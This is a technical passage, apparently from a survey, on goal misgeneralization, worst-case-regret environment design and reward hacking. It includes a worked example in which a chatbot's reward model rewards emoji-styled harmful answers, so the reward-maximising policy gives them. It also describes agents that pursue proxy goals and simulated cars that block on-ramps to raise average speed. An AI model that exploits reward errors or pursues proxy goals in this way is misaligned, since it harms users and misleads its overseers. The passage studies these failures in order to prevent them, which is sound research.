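Theorem 2 also assumes that the adversary always finds the worst levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relax this by treating training as a game between the agent and the adversary. They assume instead that the game ends in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain much by changing its strategy alone. The policy is then within ε of the best response to the mixture of levels, and the mixture is within δ of the worst for that policy.

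The policy's regret in deployment is then at most ε + δ. Its regret on the current mixture is at most ε, because some policy has no regret there, and its worst-case regret is at most δ higher. A similar result holds, with a bound of ε + η, if the adversary always responds to a policy with a mixture within η of the worst.

δ can be large even when the adversary has stopped finding worse levels. Suppose the mouse always runs to the corner and the adversary generates only mazes with the cheese there, so the regret on those mazes is zero. If the mouse would have a regret of 0.8 on some other maze, δ is at least 0.8, however long the adversary has searched without finding that maze.

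### Why the worst case uses regret

A simpler approach would be to maximise the agent's return in its worst level. This objective, called maximin return, fails when some levels are unsolvable. If walls can separate the mouse from the cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so a mouse that seeks cheese scores no better than one that runs to the corner or one that never moves. All three have zero regret in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice against adversaries that minimised return, under most training distributions about 80 percent of the mazes the adversaries stored were unsolvable.

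Dennis and colleagues give an example in which maximin return selects the worse policy. One policy earns 0 in each of two levels, and another earns 100 in one level and −1 in the other. Maximin return selects the first policy because its lowest return is 0, compared with −1 for the second. The first policy's largest regret is 100 and the second's is 1, so minimax regret selects the second.

In another of their examples, even perfect maximisation of the average return goes wrong. A score of 75 or more counts as success in each of five levels. A generalist policy scores 75 in every level. Each of five specialists scores 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different level. The specialists average 80 if all levels are equally likely, and at least one averages 80 or more under any other weighting, so maximising the average never selects the generalist. Minimax regret does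 select it, because its largest regret is 25 and each specialist's is 100.

This could not happen in the model behind Theorem 2, because a policy that observed the level could combine the specialists and earn 100 everywhere. Perfectly maximising the average return in that model would give zero regret in every level with nonzero probability in training, so the two objectives differ there only because optimisation is imperfect. If a policy sees too little of the level to combine the specialists, the objectives can differ even when optimisation is perfect.

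Dennis and colleagues prove a result for tasks where success and failure are clearly separated. Suppose the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of scores within either class, and some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. Minimax regret then selects a policy that does so, because such a policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, and failing in a solvable level gives a regret at least as large as the gap. In the example with specialists, the gap is 75 and the spread among successes is 25. Unlike Theorem 2, this result does not require a policy that is optimal in every level.

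### What average-return training does guarantee

Comparing a loss above 0.72 with one of at most 0.01 makes average return look hopeless, but it also comes with a guarantee. Let p(θ) be the probability of level θ in training and q(θ) its probability in deployment. Let G(θ) be the policy's regret in that level, and let ρ be the largest value of q(θ)/p(θ). Then

Σ q(θ)G(θ) = Σ [q(θ)/p(θ)] p(θ)G(θ) ≤ ρ Σ p(θ)G(θ) ≤ ρε.

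The sum on the left is the expected regret in deployment. Replacing each ratio by the largest one cannot reduce the total, because regret is never negative. The final step again depends on the policy observing the level, since the combined policy then achieves the best average return in training. A policy within ε of that average therefore has an expected training regret of at most ε. Under partial observation, the training regret that no policy can avoid must be added to ε before multiplying by ρ.

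Suppose α is 0.001, β is 0.9, and the mix of levels within each class stays the same. Distinguishing levels are then 900 times as likely in deployment as in training, and non-distinguishing levels are about a tenth as likely, so ρ is 900. To guarantee a deployment regret of at most 0.09, average-return training needs an ε of 0.0001. The table shows how the required ε changes with α when β is 0.9.

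| Share of distinguishing levels in training | Largest ratio ρ | ε needed with average return | ε needed with minimax expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 900 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| 0 | Unbounded | No value is enough | 0.09, if the adversary can still produce these levels |

The ratio bound is consistent with Theorem 1. In the earlier example, with α at 0.005, the ratio is 180, so an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.8, which rules nothing out because regret cannot exceed 1. No general argument could improve on the ratio, because a policy that loses 0.8 in every distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere has a training regret of 0.004 and a deployment regret of 0.72, which is 180 times as much.

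The assumption that each class keeps the same mix is strong. If the distinguishing mazes in training all have the cheese within three squares of the corner, and deployment puts it anywhere, some deployment mazes have zero probability in training and ρ is unbounded. Even when training covers every deployment level, ρ can be huge. If training draws evenly from 100,000 levels and deployment uses only one of them, ρ is 100,000.

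Similar ratios are standard in reinforcement learning theory. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a "distribution mismatch coefficient", the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state and how much weight the training distribution gives that state. For learning from a fixed dataset, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares how often each state-action pair occurs under the best policy with how often it occurs in the data. For some regression problems, *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) obtains a bound even if the ratio has no upper limit, provided that very large ratios are rare enough.

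A designer who can limit the plausible shifts can choose an option between the two extremes. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give the learner a family of ways to reweight the training distribution and seek regret bounds that hold for every member of the family. For mazes, such a family might let distinguishing levels become at most 100 times as common. Training would then not have to account for deployment in a single peculiar maze.

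### What Theorem 2 takes for granted

Minimax expected regret removes the ratio from the bound, but only by assuming that the level space includes every level that can occur in deployment. These levels may be rare in the designers' original training distribution, or absent from it, but the adversary must be able to produce them. If the maze generator cannot make a maze with two pieces of cheese, the theorem does not cover such mazes.

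The reward must also be correct throughout the level space, including in rare and strange levels that no designer has examined.

The remaining assumption is that training achieves a small ε on the minimax objective. Theorems 1 and 2 measure ε on different objectives, so setting both to 0.01 does not compare equally difficult tasks. In the example with a ratio of 900, the fair comparison is between an average error of 0.0001 and a worst-case error of 0.09. Minimax training may well make a small worst-case error easier to reach, since the adversary can show the agent rare levels as often as necessary, but the theorem does not establish that any algorithm reaches it.

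Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that earlier guarantees hold only if training reaches a Nash equilibrium. They consider convergence to one unlikely when neural networks control both the agent and the adversary, because the objective then lacks the structure that convergence proofs normally need. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the same condition for the guarantee.

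Monette and colleagues propose a provably convergent algorithm in which an adversary assigns probabilities to a fixed, finite list of levels. An added term rewards the adversary for spreading probability across levels, which makes its optimization problem well behaved. The algorithm finds an approximately stationary policy, meaning that small changes to the network's parameters would barely improve its result against the adversary's best response. Such a policy may still have high regret. Their convergence theorem does not rule out a network that always runs to the corner and that no small adjustment would improve, so it does not supply the ε that Theorem 2 requires. In their experiments, they dropped some of the theorem's assumptions because this gave better results.

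Regret is also hard to calculate, because it depends on the best possible return in every level. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second agent, the antagonist, and measuring how much higher its return is than the main agent's in the same level. Suppose that both agents always run to the corner and the adversary always puts the cheese there. Both agents then do as well as possible in the levels they see. The adversary gains nothing by moving the cheese, because both agents would miss it and the estimated regret would still be zero. The three players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, even though the main agent ignores the cheese.

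Dennis and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium of this kind the main agent does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. This guarantee holds here, but it doesn't help when the antagonist has learned the same proxy. Their stronger result treats the adversary and antagonist as a team that can change strategy together. The team could then move the cheese and fetch it, so the arrangement above would no longer be an equilibrium.

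Under the average-return objective, a developer can verify ε after training by testing on randomly drawn training levels. If every level is solvable and every episode earns either 1 or 0, about 30,000 successes in a row would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the average error is at most 0.0001. No comparable random sample can establish that worst-case regret is at most 0.09, because regret on a single unsampled level could exceed that bound. The developer would have to check every level or prove something about the unchecked ones.

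## Worst-case regret with neural networks

In a large game, no adversary can try every level, and regret can rarely be computed exactly. Practical methods of unsupervised environment design therefore search for levels where estimated regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how well two such methods prevent goal misgeneralization in maze games they built around a known proxy goal.

### Choosing the levels

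The baseline, domain randomization, is ordinary training for average return. The program draws a new batch of levels from a fixed distribution before each update of the network.

Robust prioritized level replay adds a simple adversary that keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. In about two rounds out of three, the adversary draws new random levels, and the agent plays them without learning. The adversary estimates the agent's regret on each level and keeps those with the highest estimates. In the remaining rounds, the agent trains on levels from the buffer, so it can replay a level with high estimated regret until it improves.

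ACCEL ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") also makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just trained on, and keeps the copies with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, each copy received 12 random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. One maze with the cheese away from the corner can therefore produce many similar mazes.

### Estimating regret

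Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined each adversary with two estimators of regret. The first, which works in any game, subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the best return it has ever achieved there. The second uses the best possible return, which an exact solver calculates, instead of the best achieved.

Suppose the cheese is ten steps from the mouse. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.999, the best possible return is 0.999⁹, or 0.991. If the mouse takes the shortest path to the cheese in one episode out of eight and misses it in the others, both estimators give a regret of about 0.87. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in this maze, the solver gives a regret of 0.991, but the first estimator gives 0 because the best return seen is 0.

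In the two games with cheese, the solver only has to find the shortest path. In the third game, it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and chests. The researchers included the solver to simulate better estimators than are now available, since few real tasks can be solved exactly.

### The three games

Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid, and the agent sees all of it, so the policy can observe the level, as Theorem 2 requires.

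Cheese in the Corner is the earlier example of the mouse and the top-left corner. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is at a random position in distinguishing levels.

Cheese on a Dish adds a dish, which lies under the cheese in non-distinguishing levels and usually somewhere else in distinguishing ones. Only the cheese earns a reward, and touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that reaches the dish first gets nothing. The researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's once, to encourage the network to rely on the dish.

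In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is usually sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

The researchers varied α, the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and added runs with α = 0 and α = 1 for comparison. Agents trained for 200 million steps in the cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. Each agent then played 256 new distinguishing levels. Some of these were unsolvable, so the fair comparison is with the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels (α = 1).

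### How often each method found the true goal

| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed | Results with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10 percent | Every combination succeeded at 1 percent, and some succeeded below that |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1 percent | Succeeded at shares where domain randomization failed |
| Keys and Chests | About 10 percent | ACCEL succeeded at every share tested with the solver, but did worse than domain randomization without it |

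Below these thresholds, the agents trained by domain randomization still did well in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels of the cheese games, they reliably reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, they carried more keys than they could use. So they had kept their skill but misgeneralized the goal. Given these thresholds, the 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

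ACCEL with the exact solver pursued the true goal in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001 percent. By a rough count, a run at that lowest share in a cheese game draws 1.6 million random levels, of which only 16 are distinguishing, but ACCEL's edits produced more of them. Robust prioritized level replay without the solver was the least robust adversarial method overall. The adversarial methods took about 80 minutes per run in the cheese games, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

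Longer training helped domain randomization only a little. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1 percent, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, because more training should reduce the optimisation error ε. At lower shares, domain randomization still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most adversarial methods did after 200 million.

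The network's inductive bias mattered too. When the researchers encoded the dish's position only once, all the methods were fairly robust, even at small shares of distinguishing levels. Extra copies of the position made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the adversarial methods. Neither theorem models this bias, so a developer can't use them to calculate a safe share of distinguishing levels.

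### Why the adversaries failed

Robust prioritized level replay can only replay levels it has drawn. If a share α of 0.001 percent of the levels in the training distribution are distinguishing levels, it draws about 30 of them among some 3 million levels in a full run of a cheese game. If α is zero, it draws none. In the training logs, the share of distinguishing levels falls towards zero as α falls. Estimated regret can still be low, because the agent does well on every level in the buffer.

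In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could make more distinguishing levels from an existing one but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, the edits changed the walls and the mouse's starting point but never moved the cheese. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and avoided goal misgeneralization even with α at zero.

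In another version, the last edit always reset the level's type at random, making it distinguishing with probability α. This could create distinguishing levels, but it nearly always turned copies of existing ones into non-distinguishing levels, and it did worse than edits that preserved the type. An editor should therefore be able to keep a rare feature as well as introduce it.

The problem in Keys and Chests was that the estimator understated regret in distinguishing levels. These levels have only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, and the best return seen stays well below the best possible. In the logs, an adversary using this estimator did not raise the share of distinguishing levels above their share in the training distribution, whereas one using the solver did. The faulty estimates harmed ACCEL more than level replay, probably because ACCEL's edits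 let it produce more of whatever levels the estimator favoured.

The researchers could count distinguishing levels because they knew the proxy. A developer who does not know the proxy could instead solve a sample of small levels exactly and check whether the estimator ranks them in the same order.

### Levels the agent never solves

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two common regret estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task. One compares the best return seen with the return the network predicts. The other adds up the occasions when the agent does better than predicted. The estimates tended to follow the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so the agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

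They propose selecting levels by learnability instead. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Their method, Sampling For Learnability, typically tries the current agent on 5,000 random levels and stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of each training batch comes from the stored levels and half from new random ones. It outperformed the existing adversarial methods in four domains.

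The table compares these scores when success earns 1 and failure earns 0, with no discounting.

| Level | Success rate | True regret | Best return seen minus average | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rarely solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solvable, but never solved by this agent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

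The fourth row describes an agent that has fully learned the wrong goal. It always runs to the corner, so both practical scores are zero in the levels where its regret is greatest. Learnability can still help if the agent sometimes reaches the cheese by accident, but selecting for it provides no guarantee like Theorem 2.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes an estimate based on lost opportunities. If the network predicts a return of 0.8 partway through an episode and the agent then earns nothing, the level gets a high score. In a deterministic game, this type of calculation gives a lower bound on regret if the network's predictions are exact. But learned predictions can be too high, which might give unsolvable levels high scores. The method therefore assigns zero to any level the agent has never solved, which again excludes the fourth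 row.

Rutherford and colleagues also tested exact regret, which performed about as well as learnability when they restricted the search to solvable levels. Without that restriction, selecting levels by failure rate worked poorly because it favoured unsolvable levels. So an adversary needs some way to distinguish levels that this agent never solves from levels that no agent could solve.

### When accurate estimates are not enough

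Regret stagnation can occur even when regret is computed exactly, as in the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues also showed this with a game of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The agent earns 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. It can see which lever is correct in some levels but not in others, where the rewards are ten times as large.

Guessing at random in the hidden levels gives an average return of about −9.7 when 10 is possible, a regret of 19.7. In the visible levels, even total failure gives a regret of only 2. An adversary given the exact regret therefore trained the agent almost entirely on hidden levels, and the agent performed badly even when it could see the correct lever. With the paper's method of training in rounds, the agent learned to pull the correct lever whenever it was visible.

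Beukman and colleagues note that this problem has been minor in earlier benchmarks, partly because inaccurate regret estimates happen to hide it. They expect it to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

### Convergence

Neither level replay nor ACCEL comes with a proof that training reaches the small ε that Theorem 2 needs. In their experiments, Beukman and colleagues trained each adversary for a fixed number of steps and assumed this was enough.

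The convergence theorem of Monette and colleagues guarantees only that the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one, is approximately stationary. It requires a minimum probability for each level on the adversary's list and an agent that always keeps some randomness in its actions. Its upper bound on the number of training steps needed grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of levels on the list.

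Unlike the version in the theorem, the version used in most experiments can replace levels on the list during training, use other optimisers, and select levels by learnability. Replacing levels helped in some games because a list drawn at the start may contain few useful ones.

In Minigrid, a maze benchmark where regret can be computed exactly, their method did much better than any other on the hardest solvable levels when it used regret as its score. In the more difficult XLand-Minigrid, it beat earlier methods only when it used learnability, a score the theorem does not cover. These results support the method's usefulness, but they don't show that it reached low worst-case regret over all possible levels.

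### From visited to unvisited levels

A network also has to behave well in levels it never trained on. A grid of 13 by 13 squares allows 2¹⁶⁹ arrangements of walls, or more than 10⁵⁰, while a training run visits a few million levels at most. Theorem 2 covers them all, but an actual adversary can check almost none of them.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice with the cheese confined to a square region at the corner, then tested them with cheese anywhere in the maze. The adversarial methods sometimes produced mice that found the cheese even when it was well outside the training region. Domain randomization did badly at every region size.

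They also tested one trained agent from each setting on 122 mazes that were identical except for the position of the cheese. Agents from the more advanced methods generally succeeded with the cheese in more positions, but some still had "blind spots" where they failed. An average over random levels can easily miss such failures. An agent that solved all 256 levels in a random test could still fail in up to about 1.2 percent of levels, at 95 percent confidence.

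One way to fill the gap is to assume that performance varies smoothly. A theorem in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) assumes that a small enough change in any setting of the environment barely changes the agent's performance. A finite set of representative levels can then stand in for all the others. The assumption might be reasonable for friction or wind speed. But in a maze, adding one wall, the smallest possible change, can block the only route to the cheese, so the representative set would have to include every maze.

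### Generated worlds and language-model agents

In more recent systems, a model writes new environments or tasks instead of choosing settings for a fixed game. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, traces this work to unsupervised environment design. One of its examples, OMNI-EPIC, generates the code for an environment, including the conditions that end an episode, and keeps tasks that a model rates as learnable and novel. Another, ZeroGUI, uses a vision-language model to propose tasks for a computer-using agent and to estimate rewards from screenshots of what the agent did.

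*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends environment design to pairs of tasks and levels. This could expose proxy goals that a single task never would, such as a habit of collecting keys that helps in one task but not another.

A wider range of environments makes training more likely to include distinguishing levels, but it also makes Theorem 2 harder to apply. The level space becomes whatever the model might write, so a developer can't easily state which situations the guarantee covers. Exact solvers are also rarely available. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats exact regret as intractable in complex environments and selects levels by learnability. When a model also estimates the reward, its errors carry over into any regret calculated from that reward.

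Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax regret should become more effective as AI advances, because more capable systems will make more capable adversaries. Their results partly support this, since the strongest adversary paired with the exact solver did best. But in Keys and Chests, the stronger adversary with the weaker estimator did worse than using no adversary. More capable search will probably help only if the measure of regret also improves.

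### Checking a claim of low worst-case regret

Anyone judging a claim that training achieved low worst-case regret should ask the developer for:

- A description of every kind of level the adversary could draw, edit or generate, and of any deployment situations outside that range.
- The score the regret estimator gives to a solvable level that the agent always fails, and a comparison with exact regret on levels small enough to solve.
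- Logs of the levels used in training. If the developer suspects a particular proxy, these should include the share of levels that distinguish it from the true goal, compared with their share in the original distribution.
- The result of a new search for bad levels after training has ended, using a different adversary and starting from levels the first one did not use.
- Results on the agent's worst solvable levels as well as its average. Rutherford and colleagues sample 10,000 solvable levels, pick out those where the agent does worst, and test it again on them so that bad luck in the first test does not distort the result.
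- Results from every training run, with the rule for choosing which network to deploy.
- An estimate of the regret that no policy could avoid, if the agent sees only part of its surroundings.
- The argument that extends the result to untested levels, with any assumption about smoothness stated and checked.

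## Whether the reward can be trusted in rare cases

Training a mouse in distinguishing mazes helps only if the reward in those mazes is correct. The reward was always correct in the maze games, and Theorem 2 assumes it is correct in every level. Outside games, designers usually write a reward and check it in familiar situations, or train a reward model, which is a network that predicts people's judgements. Both kinds of reward are least reliable in rare situations, which often distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal.

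A written reward can fail in rare cases because its designer did not think of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer expects only grass and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. If the robot comes to lava, its terrain detector gives a meaningless reading, so the reward becomes arbitrary and the robot may drive into the lava.

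A reward model can fail because it has seen few examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, a reward model learns from these comparisons, and the language model then trains to earn high predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this last step changes the language model's responses, so a reward model that was accurate on the old responses may be wrong about the new ones.

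An adversary that searches for high regret can make errors in the reward model more harmful. If the reward model greatly overrates some outcome in a level, the agent appears to be missing a high return there, so the adversary will keep choosing that level until the agent learns to collect the spurious reward.

### Low error, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when an accurate reward model leads to a good policy. They measure the model's expected error, the average gap between learned and true reward over the training data, divided by the range of the true reward. They rescale regret so that the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1. An error-regret mismatch occurs when the expected error is low but a policy optimal for the learned reward has high regret.

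One of their examples is a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests. People can phrase a harmful answer in countless styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and some styles will be very rare in the data. The table adds illustrative numbers for a single request.

| Response | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward | Contribution to expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
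| Refusal | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer in plain text | 0.399 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer with emoji | 0.001 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0011 |

The expected error is only 0.0011, but the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the emoji answer, so its regret is 1.

Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution safe, for a permitted error ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with an expected error of at most ε leads to a regret below L. Their positive theorem covers any distribution that gives every action in every state some probability. For each L above zero, some ε is small enough to make the distribution safe. As ε shrinks, the learned reward has to approach the true reward everywhere, until any policy that is optimal for one is good enough for the other. The following condition is sufficient:

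ε < [(1 − γ)/√2] × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest probability in the data) × L.

If the chatbot faces the same request at every step, the factor 1 − γ cancels and the condition becomes ε < 0.001 × L/√2. A regret limit of 0.1 then requires an expected error below about 0.00007. The condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much. In a realistic task, some responses are so rare that the required error is far too small to achieve.

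Their negative theorem fixes ε, the allowed expected error of the learned reward, in advance. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the actions it takes have a total probability below ε in the data. To prove this, they construct a reward model that gives the bad policy's actions slightly more than the highest true reward and is correct everywhere else. The bad policy is then optimal for the learned reward, and the expected error stays within ε because the data rarely include those actions.

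Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there are 100 harmful styles, each with a regret of at least L. No dataset can give every style more than 1 percent of the data, so at least one style is rare enough for the construction to work. Fluri and colleagues also derive linear inequalities that exactly separate safe distributions from unsafe ones, but calculating them requires knowing the true reward.

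These are worst-case results, like Lemma 1. Lukas Fluri notes in a summary of the paper that deep learning often does better than the worst case. He leaves open how far such mismatches explain the failures of deployed chatbots.

An imperfect reward might still be safe to maximise if it is unhackable. Skalse and other researchers defined a reward as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the return it assigns while lowering the true return. Their main theorem, restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), applies when policies can vary continuously, as a network's action probabilities do. An unhackable reward must then either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. Other unhackable rewards exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies.

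### Staying close to a reference policy

A common precaution is regularisation, here subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent departs from a reference policy. Training from human feedback usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original language model. For a policy that always gives one response, this divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the original model gives that response.

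Fluri and colleagues prove that the regularised policy has lower regret than the reference policy if the expected error is small enough. This again requires data that cover every action, and a reference policy that is not already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included. They also prove that, for any fixed error and penalty strength, a data distribution is unsafe if the worst policy's actions are rare enough in it. A similar result holds for training from human feedback when every prompt has some bad response that the original model is unlikely enough to give.

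Suppose the original model nearly always refuses and gives the emoji answer once in a million responses. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the penalty for always giving the emoji answer is 0.1 × 13.8, or about 1.4. If the reward model scores the emoji answer at 3 and refusal at 1, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty gives the emoji answer about 99.8 percent of the time. Yet the reward model's expected error on the original model's responses is only 0.000003. If the emoji answer were ten times rarer in the original model, the penalty for always giving it would rise by only 0.23, but the overestimate could be ten times as large for the same expected error.

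In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) obtain a stronger guarantee with a different penalty. They assume that the training reward and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive normally. When the researchers trained some cars to maximise average speed, those cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

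Let g be the policy's gain in training reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The gain in true reward, measured the same way, is then at least

[g − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence compares how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each state and take each action there. It is the average ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference policy's, weighted by the new policy's frequencies, minus 1. The theorem excludes any policy that does something the reference policy never does.

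In the chatbot table, suppose the training data are the reference policy's own responses. The correlation between the learned and true rewards is then 0.997. A policy that always refuses has a g of 0.81 and a χ² of 0.67, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.76; its actual gain is 0.82. A policy that always gives the emoji answer has a higher g, 1.02, but its χ² is 999, so the lower bound on its gain is −1.23. Maximising the bound therefore selects refusal, although the emoji answer has the higher learned reward.

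This protection depends on knowing r. A random sample of 1,000 responses has about a 37 percent chance of containing no emoji answers. The learned reward would then match the true reward on the whole sample, the estimated correlation would be 1, and the penalty would vanish.

Laidlaw and colleagues also show why penalising changes in individual actions may not be enough. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The true reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the reference policy, −599.0 after training without a penalty, −73.4 with a KL penalty on actions, and −47.6 with the χ² penalty on states and actions. Both penalised results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who cannot measure the true reward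 could not select it.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation. They obtain a tighter bound, rg − √(1 − r²)√(χ² − g²). When r is 0.8, g is 1 and χ² is 1.25, this bound guarantees a gain of 0.50, compared with 0.41 from the earlier formula. Their method also achieved better worst-case returns in experiments. But the correlation does not constrain the true reward at all in situations the reference policy never reaches.

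Penalizing departures from a reference policy can also preserve a misgeneralized goal. If the reference mouse always runs to the corner, the penalty discourages the trained mouse from fetching cheese elsewhere. These guarantees limit the harm from a bad reward relative to the reference policy, but they do not establish that the reference policy pursues the true goal.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

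Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for one version of this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which the true return rises and then falls as training improves the policy's score on an imperfect reward. They found it in 19.3 percent of their experiments, which covered many small environments and randomly chosen rewards.

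The paper explains the pattern geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function defines a direction through it. Training moves the point roughly in the direction that raises the training reward fastest. If the directions for the training reward and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the true return also rises at first. When the point reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

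If designers know that the angle between the training reward and the true reward is at most θ, Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop when the gain in training reward per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times its largest possible rate. For θ = 30 degrees, the threshold is half the largest rate. A step at angle φ to the training reward increases that reward in proportion to cos φ. The true reward could lie a further θ away from the step, so the step could lower it if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ.

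The rule prevented a fall in true return in every experiment. But it is based on the worst case for the true reward, so it often stops training too soon, and on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The paper also bounds the remaining regret. If both rewards have length 1, regret is at most the diameter of the solid minus cos θ times the distance between the first and last policies. With a diameter of 2, a distance of 1.5 and θ equal to 30 degrees, the bound is 0.7. If training stops almost at once, the distance is close to zero and the bound is close to the full diameter, so it guarantees almost nothing.

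Karwowski and colleagues also show how to find the policy with the best worst-case return over all rewards within an angle θ of the training reward. They maximize movement along the training reward minus tan θ times any movement at right angles to it. The two have equal weight at 45 degrees, and the weight on the penalty grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees.

Both methods need a correct upper limit on the angle θ. If the true angle is larger than this limit, early stopping may do no better than ordinary training. Designers can't calculate the limit from a reward model's average error alone, because the angle also depends on states and actions that are missing from the data.

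### Objectives that leave something out

Some errors come from a reward that omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of desirable attributes that compete for limited resources. The objective includes only some of them. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

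One of their examples is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 for each and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5.

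Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their condition, compactness, means roughly that, for any chosen level of utility, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either unattainable or worse than that level. The condition holds exactly when optimizing every incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any such level, provided some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

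In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that this condition misses the central problem. The condition does not establish that utility will fall in a given case, because the attributes may have floors that limit the damage, as they do in the example. It also excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although an incomplete objective can still do harm under such a function.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best state keeps some unmentioned attribute above its minimum, so maximising the incomplete objective cannot reach a best state. Under Actual Balance, some unmentioned attribute is currently above its minimum, and any attainable state that minimises it is worse than the present one. Maximising the objective therefore eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Both conditions hold for the recommendation system that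 starts with a utility of 18, since the highest utility possible with diversity at 0 is 17.3. If its attributes start at 1, 1, 5 and 5 instead, only Minimal Balance holds, and utility rises from 12 to 14.1. Neither condition determines how soon the harm begins.

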